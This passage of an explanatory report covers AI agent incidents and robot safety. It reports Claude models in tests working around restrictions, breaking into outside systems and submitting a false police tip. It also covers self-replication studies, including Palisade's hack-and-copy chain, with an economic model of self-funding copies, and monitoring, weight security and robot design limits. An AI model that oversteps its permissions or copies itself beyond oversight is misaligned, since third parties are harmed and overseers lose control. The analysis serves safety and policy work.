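- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages

US federal, state and local agencies ran some of the websites. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency and judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

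The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's job was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it came to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips on unsolved murders, and submitted a tip saying it might have information about one of them. The site's records show that the tip was marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police, who first heard of it when Anthropic told them on 7 October.

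The incident is weak evidence of how capable Claude is, because filling in a web form takes no special ability. A small model with a live connection was enough to do it. The harm was slight because of a spam filter that had nothing to do with Anthropic. If the tip had been more convincing, a detective might have wasted days on it, and a grieving family might have heard that there was news.

Anthropic attributes most of these actions to what it calls "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Many of the tasks were ambiguous or impossible, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). Persistence caused the actions, and network access determined who was affected. An agent that keeps attempting an impossible task may end up on a government server if it has a live connection,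 whereas on an isolated computer it wastes some electricity.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same partner. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Blocking internet access was a sensible limit, but apparently nobody had checked that it was in force. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than some it had disclosed earlier.

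The incidents also took a long time to find. A search of about 141,000 transcripts turned up three. The fourth happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found nothing else of similar severity, though relying on Claude to do the review limits how reassuring that is. Anthropic says each incident involved one copy of Claude acting alone, with no attempt to coordinate with other agents or conceal anything.

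In another case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That percentage doesn't apply to everyday use, because the task was a hacking exercise and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

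Europa Press also reports that OpenAI paused the training of one of its most advanced models after similar incidents involving US government sites and a United Nations site.

### Taking the connection away

Anthropic had already cut internet access for some of its riskiest cybersecurity tests. In October it extended this to all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards and monitoring stop this kind of behaviour, Europa Press reports. AISI also no longer enables internet access by default.

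Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for a model probing the edges of its test environment or unexpectedly getting online. When the program flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company is also changing Claude's training to make the model less likely to misbehave.

Machine designers would rank these measures much as they rank fences and warning signs. Removing the connection is inherently safe design because it works whatever the model does. The monitoring program is a safeguard and will sometimes fail. Retraining makes a workaround less likely but doesn't change the agent's reach.

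Removing the connection makes the tests less realistic, though. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of dangerous AI behaviour and judged that none of them carries over well to real use. For the most dangerous abilities, they suspect that responsible research can never fully close the gap between tests and real use. A model tested without live websites will first encounter one while working for a customer. Testers could use a recorded copy of the web, in which a form accepts an entry and sends it nowhere, but a recording can't respond the way a real site does.

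The suspension is also limited to Anthropic's evaluations, whereas the October report covers the company's internal use of Claude as well. Customers buy agents largely to do things online. Internet access is usually a convenience in a test, but a product that books travel can't work without it, so the designer has to restrict which sites the agent may use and what it may do there instead.

### What a software copy needs

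AI companies routinely run many copies of the same model at once. The worry is an unapproved copy that can make more copies and runs where its developer can't switch it off. Uuk and colleagues divide this kind of copying into exfiltration, in which a model copies its own files to an outside server, and adaptation, in which it gets itself working there.

Von Neumann's scheme for a self-copying machine fits software well. The model's files are the description, and the copier is a command that every computer already has. The constructor is the computer that reads and runs the files, and is the only expensive component. A copy needs no new parts as long as a suitable computer is available.

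Four things are still necessary:

| A copy needs | Where an agent might get it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The model's files | The server it runs on, or a public download | The developer's security, if the files are secret |
| Computing to run on | Rented or hijacked machines | Few machines are powerful enough |
| Money or access | Earnings, theft, or a weakness in somebody's system | Identity checks and security |
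| Persistence | Restarting after a crash, moving when discovered | People who notice and shut it down |

An agent often has no local copy of the model files it would need to replicate itself. One that sorts email on a laptop, for example, typically runs on the developer's servers and sends only its commands to the laptop. The makers of open-weight models, however, publish the files, so an agent can download them like anyone else.

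A model with 122 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up most of its files, takes up 244 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in two bytes. A connection that carries one gigabit a second could copy those files in about 33 minutes. Running the model takes at least four AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At an assumed but plausible rent of $2.50 an hour per chip, running the copy on four chips would cost $240 a day.

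An agent's closure varies widely across the things it needs. It is zero for chips, which the agent can't make, and will stay zero until AI can run chip plants. This hardly matters while chips are easy to rent, because the agent, like Lipson's rabbits in a forest, can find what it needs without making it. Money constrains the agent more than its inability to make chips does.

Suppose each new copy also requires a deposit of a week's rent, $1,680, which the computing company holds while the copy runs. A copy that earns $300 a day has $60 left after rent, so it can pay for another copy after 28 days. If every copy does the same, their number doubles every 28 days. If each earns $250 a day, the number doubles every 168 days. A copy that earns $230 a day can't cover its rent, so it runs out of money and stops. The half-hour it takes to move the files has almost no effect on these results.

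An agent that runs on hijacked computers pays nothing for them, and its growth depends on how many suitable machines have weak security. Most household gadgets are unsuitable. For instance, none of the Shark vacuum cleaners could have run a large language model.

### Tests of self-copying

In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They told two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, to copy themselves, and gave them software for running commands on a computer. Meta's model produced a separate working copy in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%. In a 2025 follow-up, researchers tested 32 AI systems and reported that 11 could copy themselves, including some small enough to run on a personal computer.

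The results attracted attention mostly because of the paper's title, and the set-up was easier than the title suggests. The researchers asked the model to copy itself, so the study did not test whether a model would do so unprompted. The model's files were already within reach, and the agent did not have to get past any security or pay for anything. It only had to copy some files and start a program, with some troubleshooting along the way. That was a real achievement for the models of 2024, but it covers only the easiest part of the list.

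AISI's RepliBench (Black and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI models can get resources, obtain a model's files, set up a copy on new computers and keep it running. AISI tried five models on 20 groups of tasks. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the groups, or on nine when only the hardest versions of the tasks were counted. The models could rent computing power and take model files protected by simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would last. AISI concluded that they posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time.

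Scoring a model on whether it succeeds at least once in ten attempts is generous. If the attempts are independent, a model with only a 6.7% chance on each one has an even chance of passing. This scoring is fair for a step that an agent can repeat freely, such as applying for an account, but too lenient for stealing files, where the first failure may alert the people guarding them.

An agent's success rates on individual steps also don't directly show how likely it is to copy itself from start to finish. If an agent has an even chance at each of four steps and gets one try at each, it completes all four about 6% of the time. But an agent that fails at identity checks can avoid them by breaking into a computer instead of renting one, so failure at one step doesn't prove that it can't complete the process. For this reason, *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) uses separate scores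 for making a working copy and for whether copying persists and works on different kinds of computer.

Scores rose quickly after RepliBench appeared. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reported that two models scored above 60% on its self-replication tests. AISI had seen no model try to copy itself spontaneously, and thought an attempt would be unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

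In May 2026 Palisade Research, the group that ran the shutdown tests on a robot dog, combined the steps. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports an agent that broke into another computer, transferred all its own files there and started a working copy. The copy then did the same on a further computer, for a chain of three hops. Palisade says that, to its knowledge, nobody had shown this before, because agents in earlier work already had access to the target. Because the copy also copied itself, this counts as full self-replication, unlike the budding robots' results so far.

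Palisade also tested two stronger models whose developers keep the weights secret. Claude Opus 4.6 broke in and installed a working payload 81% of the time, well ahead of GPT-5.4. Neither model could access its own weights, so the payload was the 122-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5. Any further spread would have depended on the skill of that model, which is probably weaker than Opus 4.6. The 81% figure is therefore good evidence of Opus 4.6's ability to break in, but not a rate of self-replication.

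An agent can spread even if most of its attacks fail. Suppose defenders shut down every copy, but only after it has attacked *k* other computers, and each attack succeeds with probability *p*. The number of copies grows whenever *p* × *k* is greater than 1. At an 81% success rate, two attacks per copy would be enough, and at 10% it would take more than ten. So spread depends mainly on how many vulnerable machines are within reach and how fast people respond. Palisade's test measured neither, and its chain of copies was only three hops long. Because the agents hijacked their computers, the test also didn't show whether an agent could earn enough to pay for its own computing.

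None of these tests shows that a model would want to copy itself, or behave as if it did. Two reports try to test this without asking the agent for a copy. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), an agent looks after a service on a cluster of computers, and testers watch whether it decides by itself to make copies when the load becomes heavy or resources run short. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) uses the same kind of cluster and tracks how many copies the agent makes and whether they work.

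This is closer to how companies use agents, but it is hard to interpret because starting extra copies of a program is the normal way to handle heavy load, and a human administrator would do it too. An agent that adds two copies inside the company's cluster, where anyone in charge can delete them, hasn't escaped. Copying is more concerning if the agent makes far more copies than the job needs or puts them where nobody can delete them.

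Uuk and colleagues give the evidence on autonomous replication their lowest grade, "speculative", because they see the Fudan and RepliBench results as conflicting. Their lead author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so bias would more likely have raised the grade. Still, the grade looks too low. The two results are compatible, since Fudan showed that models could do the easy part and RepliBench showed that early-2025 models couldn't do all of the hard part. The review also assessed only studies found by August 2025, well before Palisade's chain. On the newer evidence, AI agents can complete the whole cycle against computers they are able to break into. Whether they could keep it going against people trying to stop them is still unknown.

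### Limits on reach and copying

Narrow permissions would have prevented the false tip in Philadelphia. An agent that collects example tasks from web pages needs to read the pages but not submit anything, so its tools could lack that function. The limit has to be in the tool because the model may work around an instruction not to submit forms. Such a limit is awkward for an agent with broad duties. An assistant that books a doctor's appointment has to send sensitive forms to strangers, and asking the owner to confirm each one removes much of the convenience.

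Having no internet access by default goes a step further, because somebody has to justify each connection, much as Borenstein and Miller proposed for robots in 2013. The four hacking incidents show how this default fails. A misconfigured test looks the same as a correct one until something goes wrong, so the default needs a check from outside the agent's environment, such as an attempt to reach a public website before each run.

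Protecting a model's files blocks copying at its first step. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists 38 ways in which somebody might steal them. Because the files are large, a data centre can slow theft by capping the rate at which data leaves the servers that hold them. At one megabyte a second, moving 244 gigabytes takes almost three days, and at a tenth of that speed it takes four weeks. Legitimate traffic is mostly text and needs little bandwidth, though a busy service has to set the cap high enough for all its customers. Protecting the files isn't an option for open-weight models, which were the ones that copied themselves in the Fudan and Palisade tests.

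Computing providers could check who rents their machines. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. RepliBench offers some support for this approach, since passing identity checks was among the tasks the tested models handled worst. But those models date from early 2025, and an agent could pass the check using a stolen identity or a willing human partner. Customer checks also wouldn't stop an agent from using hijacked computers.

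Two international statements address self-copying directly. The Asilomar AI Principles, from a 2017 conference in California, don't forbid it, although they are often cited as opposing it. The twenty-second principle is that systems should be subject to "strict safety and control measures" if they improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity. The Beijing statement of March 2024, from a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists, is much stricter. Its signatories, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, say that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance".

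As worded, the Beijing rule restricts what a system is able to do. According to the Fudan evidence, several published models had the prohibited ability within a year, and nobody can recall their files. A ban on making or permitting unapproved copies would be easier to obey and enforce, because a company can keep records of the copies it has approved. The ban would still have to define approval. Requiring a person to approve each copy would halt ordinary cloud services, which add and remove copies of programs every minute. Approving a maximum number of copies in advance, within a named set of computers, would suit these services and still rule out a copy on somebody else's machine.

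Neither statement binds anyone. The closest thing to a binding rule is the European Union's AI Act, which requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Its preamble mentions models "making copies of themselves" as one such risk. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply and, as Uuk and colleagues note, lists loss of control among four systemic risks to assess. A company that has assessed the risks and taken reasonable precautions may still release a model that can copy itself.

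## Combinations of features and the case for limited-purpose robots

An AI agent without a body needs people or robots to do its physical work. The most useful robot would be one that could travel to the job, handle the tools and take instructions over a network, and each of these abilities increases potential harm. Combining such features also makes ordinary faults and security breaches worse, often by more than the sum of the features' separate effects.

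### How features multiply

Expected harm is likelihood × number of robots × severity × duration, so increasing one factor also increases the effect of the others. Suppose a maker has sold 100 connected delivery robots, with a 1% chance each year of a breach that reaches them all. A hijacked robot does 10 points of harm an hour until its battery runs out after two hours. The expected harm is 0.01 × 100 × 10 × 2, or 20 points a year.

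The next model has stronger motors that double the severity and a bigger battery that doubles the duration, and it sells twice as well. The expected harm is 0.01 × 200 × 20 × 4, or 160 points, eight times as much. If each change had added 20 points, the total would have been 80.

Small changes compound in the same way. A 20% rise in each of the four quantities roughly doubles the expected harm, but a safety review that considers each feature separately might approve every change.

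Multiplying can also overstate the harm, because some features offset others. If the maker can use the connection to stop the new robots within 15 minutes instead of four hours, the expected harm falls from 160 points to 10, which is half the expected harm of the old model.

In other cases, multiplying understates the potential harm, because some harmful acts require two features together. A robot arm fixed to a kitchen worktop can't take a knife to the bedroom, and a wheeled robot without hands can't pick one up. A robot with wheels and hands can do both, and removing either feature would eliminate this hazard rather than halve it.

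Makers are already improving several features at once. In October 2026 Unitree showed its H2-X humanoid lifting the front of a car. Global Times' *Unitree unveils H2-X ‘Kung Fu Legend Guardian’* (2026) reports that the H2-X runs for up to eight hours, compared with three for the standard H2. The longer running time could matter in an incident, because bystanders would struggle to restrain a robot that strong and might have to wait for its battery to run out.

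### RAND's argument

In their September 2025 paper for RAND, Vermeer and colleagues worry most about robots that combine high mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing to run an advanced AI. They are thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they describe as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. Their argument has five steps:

1. Robots, including self-driving cars and drones, are spreading and will vastly outnumber the officials who oversee them.
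2. Outsiders can hijack robots through their software.
3. Mobility, dexterity and onboard computing together let a robot perform almost any physical act, so whoever hijacks it can do the same.
4. AGI could help an attacker to break into many robots and direct them all at once, or it could do so itself.
5. Large numbers of such robots are therefore a danger to the whole country, "one software update or hack away" from attacking it.

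The harms they consider range from one person stalking another with a hijacked robot to a hostile state attacking the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. They estimate that the port attack would endanger a million people and disrupt a third of American container-shipping capacity.

Companies installed about 542,000 conventional industrial robots in 2024 (Kitson, *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025*, 2026), but few of these have the combination of features that worries RAND. Humanoids come closest, and estimates of their number in 2025 vary widely. The International Federation of Robotics counted 7,000 sold, including only those for industrial and professional use (Reuters, *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year*, 2026). The research firm Omdia counted more than 13,000 (Fortune, 2026), and Counterpoint Research counted 16,000 installed (*Global Humanoid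 Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*).

Humanoid robot shipments have grown quickly since then. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates for the first half of 2026 that range from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) cites Counterpoint's count of over 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter and over 38,000 in the first nine months. A fourth quarter equal to the third would bring the year's total to about 54,000. Counterpoint's earlier forecast of more than 100,000 humanoids in all by 2027 now looks low.

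Even so, the world has tens of thousands of humanoids, whereas RAND warns of "millions" of robots that an adversary might take over. Omdia expects yearly shipments of advanced robots to pass one million only in the early 2030s. Most current humanoids don't do industrial work. Counterpoint Research (2026) puts the share in manufacturing at 13% and the share in warehousing and logistics at 5%.

The evidence is strongest for the claim that outsiders can hijack robots, and it includes the flaws in Unitree's humanoids and the Shark vacuums. American security officials relied on a similar case in 2026, when somebody gained access to as many as 7,000 robots in American homes, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). This seems to be the DJI flaw, but those vacuums were in 24 countries, so the number in American homes must have been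 smaller. Nobody is yet known to have hijacked a fleet of robots to injure people.

Makers of such robots are still working towards machines that can perform almost any physical act. MERICS cites an assessment that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans". However, even a slow robot can start a fire, so a hijacker may not need an efficient one.

Onboard computing seems less essential than RAND suggests, because a connected robot can take its instructions from a model on a distant server. The model that copied itself in Palisade Research's tests needed at least four data-centre chips, which would be a heavy load for a battery-powered robot. Onboard computing matters most after defenders cut the connection, so leaving it out of a robot achieves little if the robot stays connected.

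The fourth step was mostly a forecast in 2025. RAND cited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who predicted that AGI could arrive before 2030, and surveys of researchers who thought it might take longer. AI has advanced very quickly since then, and Palisade's agents have broken into one computer after another without human help. Whether today's best models count as AGI depends on the definition, but an attacker wouldn't need AGI to find a flaw that many robots share. Directing thousands of hijacked robots through skilled physical work is still a forecast. In Wuhan about a hundred robotaxis failed together, but they only stopped, which requires no coordination.

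The evidence therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that one flaw can give an outsider control of many robots. The national danger depends on much larger numbers and on coordination that nobody has demonstrated. RAND doesn't claim that such an attack is likely, and it expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings. Its researchers later ran an exercise four times in which participants played senior American officials facing a "Robot Insurgency" (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). Such exercises can expose gaps in a government's plans but can't show how likely the attack is.

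### A wider list of risks

RAND considers mainly deliberate attacks. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, cover much more in a paper on AI systems that act in the physical world. They sort the risks into four groups:

- Physical risks include accidents as well as attacks. For example, a humanoid might put a full glass of milk on a tilted table.
- Informational risks include spying and false answers.
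- Economic risks include lost jobs, greater inequality and the concentration of power among robot owners.
- Social risks include discrimination, unclear legal responsibility and unhealthy attachment to robots.

Combining features also multiplies some informational risks. A fixed camera records one room, but a robot carrying the same camera can record the whole house. Limiting a robot's features would therefore reduce informational as well as physical risks.

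Limiting robots to narrow purposes would do much less to reduce the economic risks. Perlo and colleagues point out that these risks may arise because robots work "too well", so there may be no fault or intruder to guard against. A single-purpose machine can still replace a worker, as factory robots have done for decades.

The paper reviews rules in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, and finds that they cover physical and informational risks the most, while coverage of economic risks is seriously lacking. It also finds no settled policy on whether robots should be allowed to build other robots. The paper's list of risks includes both documented privacy leaks and a possible coup by robot owners, but doesn't rank them by likelihood, so it is more useful for spotting omissions than for setting priorities.

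### Least functionality in a hospital

Least functionality is the design rule that a machine gets only the features its task requires. Vermeer and colleagues take it from cybersecurity, where administrators switch off functions that a computer doesn't need. They propose that designers start with the minimum and justify each addition. A designer might leave out hands, or extra joints, sensors or computing power.

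A robot that carries medicines and blood samples around a hospital shows how the rule might work. It needs wheels, motors that can move its full load, a locked compartment, distance sensors, a map, a battery and a stop button. It also needs a local radio link to receive jobs and call lifts. A designer who started from a general-purpose robot could strike out the following:

| Feature removed | What the removal prevents |
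|---|---|
| Arms and hands | Opening a drug cupboard, pulling out a patient's drip or picking up a scalpel |
| Legs | Falling on someone after a loss of power, or leaving the floor by the stairs |
| Speeds above 1 m/s | Harder collisions: a loaded 100 kg robot carries 50 joules at 1 m/s but 200 at 2 m/s |
| Internet connection | Direct control from outside the hospital |
| Microphone and language model | Obeying a visitor's spoken commands or recording bedside conversations |
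| Cameras | Filming patients, or acting on text that somebody has printed |
| Automatic battery changes | Running on after staff lock away the spare batteries |

Removing these features has drawbacks. A nurse has to unload the robot, and the maker can't repair its software remotely. A simple laser scanner detects objects only in a flat slice of the room, so it may miss an overhanging bed table that a camera would detect. Removing one feature can also create a need for another. The robot has no finger to press the lift button, which is one reason it needs the radio link.

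Some hazards remain because they are part of the job. The robot can still deliver the wrong drug, block a corridor in an emergency or knock over a frail patient. The hospital has to manage these hazards with safeguards such as bumpers and label checks at the bedside.

The hospital might save money by buying a mass-produced humanoid and disabling its arms in software. That would prevent many accidents, but an intruder or a faulty update could switch the arms back on, which could not happen with a robot built without arms.

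### Objections to limited-purpose robots

A general-purpose robot is valuable because its owner doesn't have to decide in advance what it will do. Few homes have room for separate machines to fold laundry, load the dishwasher and tidy up toys. RAND accepts that the same capabilities make a robot both more useful and more harmful.

This objection is strongest in homes, where tasks vary. Generality is worth less in a hospital corridor or a warehouse, where one task repeats all day. MERICS reports that in 2025 China made 12,800 humanoids and 556,000 industrial robots, most of them fixed and built for one purpose. Buyers whose task doesn't change apparently still prefer a specialised machine, though humanoids are newer and may catch up as they improve.

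One general-purpose robot might also replace several dangerous machines. If five specialised machines each have an expected harm of 2 points a year, and a humanoid that does all their work has 6, the humanoid is safer than the five combined. It can be in only one place at a time, and its owner has only one machine to update. But a robot that both cooks and gardens can carry a kitchen knife outside, which neither specialised machine could do. Specialised machines from five different makers are also less likely to share a flaw. Without measurements from real households, nobody can say which arrangement is safer.

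Bans on combinations of features require agreement that they are necessary, as well as enforcement. RAND warns that makers could obey the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose, and that there may be too many robots to inspect. Enforcement should be easier for robots' bodies than for their software, because an inspector can see whether a robot has hands but not which AI model it will run after its next update. Buyers can also require least functionality without a ban. A hospital, for example, can write it into a purchase order.

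A capable attacker can do great harm with crude machines. RAND's port scenario relies mostly on vehicles and drones, so removing the hands from humanoids would do little to prevent it. This is a good reason not to expect limited-purpose robots to stop a hostile state. They offer more protection against an intruder who has to use whatever robot is already in the house, because a robot vacuum cleaner can't wield a kitchen knife.

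### Restrictions by context

RAND concedes that there are few, if any, ways to restrict combinations of features everywhere without an economic cost. It therefore proposes that the rules depend on where a robot works as well as what it can do. Specialised robots such as vacuum cleaners would face few rules in homes and offices, and more around vulnerable people or on military bases. They would be banned from the most critical sites, such as military command centres and the Oval Office. Armed, generally capable robots run by AGI would be illegal to make or sell for any civilian use.

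The paper suggests other possible rules, including some on wireless links and updates. One of them would keep AGI out of the software that controls mobile robots and allow only narrower AI, trained for navigation and the robot's task. That would suit the hospital robot. But general AI models already plan household robots' work from spoken requests, so a strict version of the rule could remove much of a general-purpose robot's versatility.

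Rules based on place are weaker when the robot can move. A humanoid that is legal in a flat can walk to a building where it isn't, and its owner can sell it to someone who works there. Guards would have to keep it out, or the robot would need a reliable built-in limit on where it can go.

The United States already has a rule that depends on a combination of features, though for different reasons. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred new models of foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" from the American market unless the Department of War approves them. According to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, a device must meet all four of these criteria:

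- It can move or navigate on the ground.
- It can operate at a distance from a human operator.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station.
- It has a sensor, a network connection and software that controls functions such as navigation.

The rule exempts robot arms bolted to a factory floor. Its definition doesn't mention strength or hands, so it treats a robot vacuum much like a humanoid. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains that a robot is also exempt, whatever it can do, if its maker builds it in the United States with enough American components. The FCC's *FACT SHEET* (2026) adds that shops may keep selling models the agency has already approved and that federal agencies may still buy banned robots.

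The rule therefore does more to limit dependence on foreign suppliers than to limit dangerous features. It may also discourage network connections, because a device must meet every criterion to fall under the definition, and a foreign maker could in principle stay outside it by leaving the connection out.

### The pledge not to arm robots

In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree promised not to arm their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or help others to do so. In their letter, printed in Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022), they argued that weapons are especially dangerous on robots that are widely available, work remotely or autonomously, and can reach places where people live and work. They also promised to review customers' plans "when possible" and to explore technical features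 that might prevent misuse, but said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

The pledge has not kept weapons off Unitree's robots. The Reuters journalist Michael Martina reported in August 2026 that Chinese state television had shown a modified Unitree B1 robot dog firing a rifle. The research firm Kharon describes a Chinese military video from April 2025 in which a smaller Unitree model, the Go2, fires a rifle mounted on its back. US Marines also attached a rocket launcher to a Unitree Go1 in autumn 2023 and fired it remotely.

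None of this proves that Unitree armed a robot itself. The company says that its products are for civilian use and that it doesn't sell to China's military. It is unclear how the army got the robots. The German broadcaster DW also found that a widely shared video of armed Unitree humanoids was AI-generated.

The promise to review customers' plans looks weaker. Kharon found that at least eight universities that bought Unitree products held licences for classified defence work. One of them, North University of China, stated in documents from December 2022, two months after the pledge, that its purchase was for "weapon science and technology". Unitree may not have seen those documents, but the university's specialism was public knowledge. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies.

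Resale makes such reviews harder. Around the time of the pledge, Russian media showed a Go1 carrying a rocket launcher, and Unitree told the South China Morning Post that it couldn't trace the robot because resellers had handled it. Price probably matters too, because a company that sells a few expensive robots directly can find out much more about its buyers. Unitree sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025, and a Go2 costs about $1,600, compared with $75,000 for Boston Dynamics' Spot.

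The pledge also binds only those who signed it, and Ghost Robotics did not. Martina reports that the company has delivered about 1,000 of its Vision 60 robots, mainly to armed forces and government agencies. The signatories wrote that their commitment was not enough and asked governments to prohibit misuse. RAND's proposed ban would partly meet that request by making it illegal to sell armed general-purpose robots to civilians, at least if AGI controls them. The ban would not apply to armies, and unless it also covered owners, someone could still buy an ordinary robot dog and attach a gun to it.

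## Conflicts between safety measures, and what standards and laws require

A measure that protects people from one danger can expose them to another. For example, a robot without a radio is hard to control from a distance, whether someone is trying to hijack it or to stop it.

### Cutting the connection

Borenstein and Miller asked whether each robot strictly needs the internet. The answer depends partly on what people would lose by cutting it off. Suppose a maker has 1,000 delivery robots and can sell them with or without a connection, on these invented assumptions:

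- With the connection, there is a 2% chance a year of a breach that reaches every robot. Each robot then does 10 points of harm an hour for two hours.
- With or without it, there is a 10% chance a year that the maker discovers a dangerous bug. The bug does 0.01 points of harm per robot per hour until somebody repairs it.
- Over the connection, the repair reaches every robot after a day. Without it, technicians update 20 robots a day, so the average robot waits 25 days.

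| Fleet | Harm from breaches | Harm from the bug | Total points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected | 400 | 24 | 424 |
| Unconnected | 0 | 600 | 600 |

The connected fleet is safer here only because someone ends the breach quickly. If the breach lasted more than about three hours, the unconnected fleet would be safer.

American regulators ran into this conflict in July 2026, when the FCC barred new models of foreign-made robots. Since December 2025, its rules had stopped makers from modifying any equipment on its list of security risks, including units it had already approved. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) acknowledges that this would have blocked security updates to robots already in use. On the day it listed the robots, the agency waived the rule for software updates until at least 1 January 2029. It had listed foreign-made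 drones on 22 December 2025 but didn't exempt them from the rule until 21 January 2026.

If the waiver lapses, robots in American homes will keep any flaw that researchers find afterwards. Sidley notes that the waiver doesn't cover hardware changes, so a foreign maker apparently can't add a separate radio stop to a model the agency has already approved.

### The remote stop

The EU's Machinery Regulation provides for a human supervisor for autonomous mobile machines. The supervisor can stop a machine, restart it or bring it to a safe position, according to *The new machinery regulation is published*, a summary by the European farm-machinery association CEMA. An intruder who gets into the supervisor's control channel may be able to give the same three commands. A false stop can strand a robot on a crossing, a false restart can set an arm moving while a technician is leaning over it, and a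 false order to move can send a machine into a crowd.

Suppose a city has 200 delivery robots. Remote stops cut short 20 incidents a year and prevent 30 points of harm each time, or 600 points a year. Once in ten years, an intruder stops all 200 robots at once. Twenty of them are on crossings, where each causes 100 points of harm, so false stops cause an average of 200 points of harm a year. The remote stop is still worth having because it prevents three times as much harm as it causes.

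If the intruder can also drive the robots through the channel, and each of the 200 does 10 points of harm an hour for four hours, the attack does 8,000 points of harm. That averages 800 points a year, more than the remote stop prevents.

If the remote channel could only stop robots, an intruder couldn't use it to steer one at a pedestrian, but somebody would have to walk to the crossing and push each stopped robot out of the way. As a compromise, the supervisor could send a robot to the nearest safe parking place, with the robot choosing the route and avoiding obstacles itself. An intruder could then clear the pavements of robots but couldn't easily aim one at a pedestrian.

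Designers also have to decide how easy it should be to stop a robot. A radio stop that works from any phone would let a prankster halt a whole fleet, but requiring a login would prevent bystanders from using it in an emergency. One solution is to put an open stop button on the robot's body and give its operator a protected radio stop. Bystanders could then stop the robot in an emergency, and a prankster using the buttons would have to stop the robots one at a time.

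### A grip too weak to hold

Vermeer and colleagues suggest limiting the grip strength and range of motion of elder-care robots so that they don't pinch people while lifting them. They don't say how weak the grip should be, and a robot that is too weak will drop things. A gripper that squeezes an object between two pads holds it only while

2 × μ × N ≥ m × g

Here μ is the coefficient of friction, N is the force from each pad, m is the object's mass and g is 9.81 m/s². If μ is 0.3 and each pad presses with 140 N, the limit for sustained contact with a hand, the gripper can hold up to 8.6 kg. If the object gets wet and μ halves, the gripper can hold only 4.3 kg, so it would drop a 5 kg load it had been carrying safely.

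Dropping a patient can do much more harm than pinching one. An 80 kg patient who falls 0.8 metres hits the floor with about 630 joules of energy, more than the 70 kg humanoid that toppled over in the earlier example.

For lifting people, a sling is a better solution than a weak grip. A sling that supports the patient over 2,000 cm² presses with an average of only 0.4 N/cm², so the robot can lift without squeezing hard anywhere, though its arm could still crush someone who got underneath it. Brakes that lock when the power fails keep the patient in the air, but they also hold anyone trapped under the arm, so the robot needs a manual release that lowers it slowly.

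### Updates by wire and a reserved channel

To resolve the first two conflicts, RAND proposes that robots accept new software only while at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station. While working, they would ignore all radio signals except those on one encrypted channel reserved for authorised people. These people, whom Vermeer and colleagues compare to air traffic controllers, could steer a robot away from danger.

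The proposal has clear advantages. Robots would get updates regularly because they have to charge anyway, and a faulty update couldn't take effect while a robot was crossing a road. In the example of 1,000 delivery robots, repairs would still arrive within about a day if every robot charged daily. If the proposal also cut the chance of a breach from 2% to 0.2%, the expected harm would fall from 424 points a year to 64.

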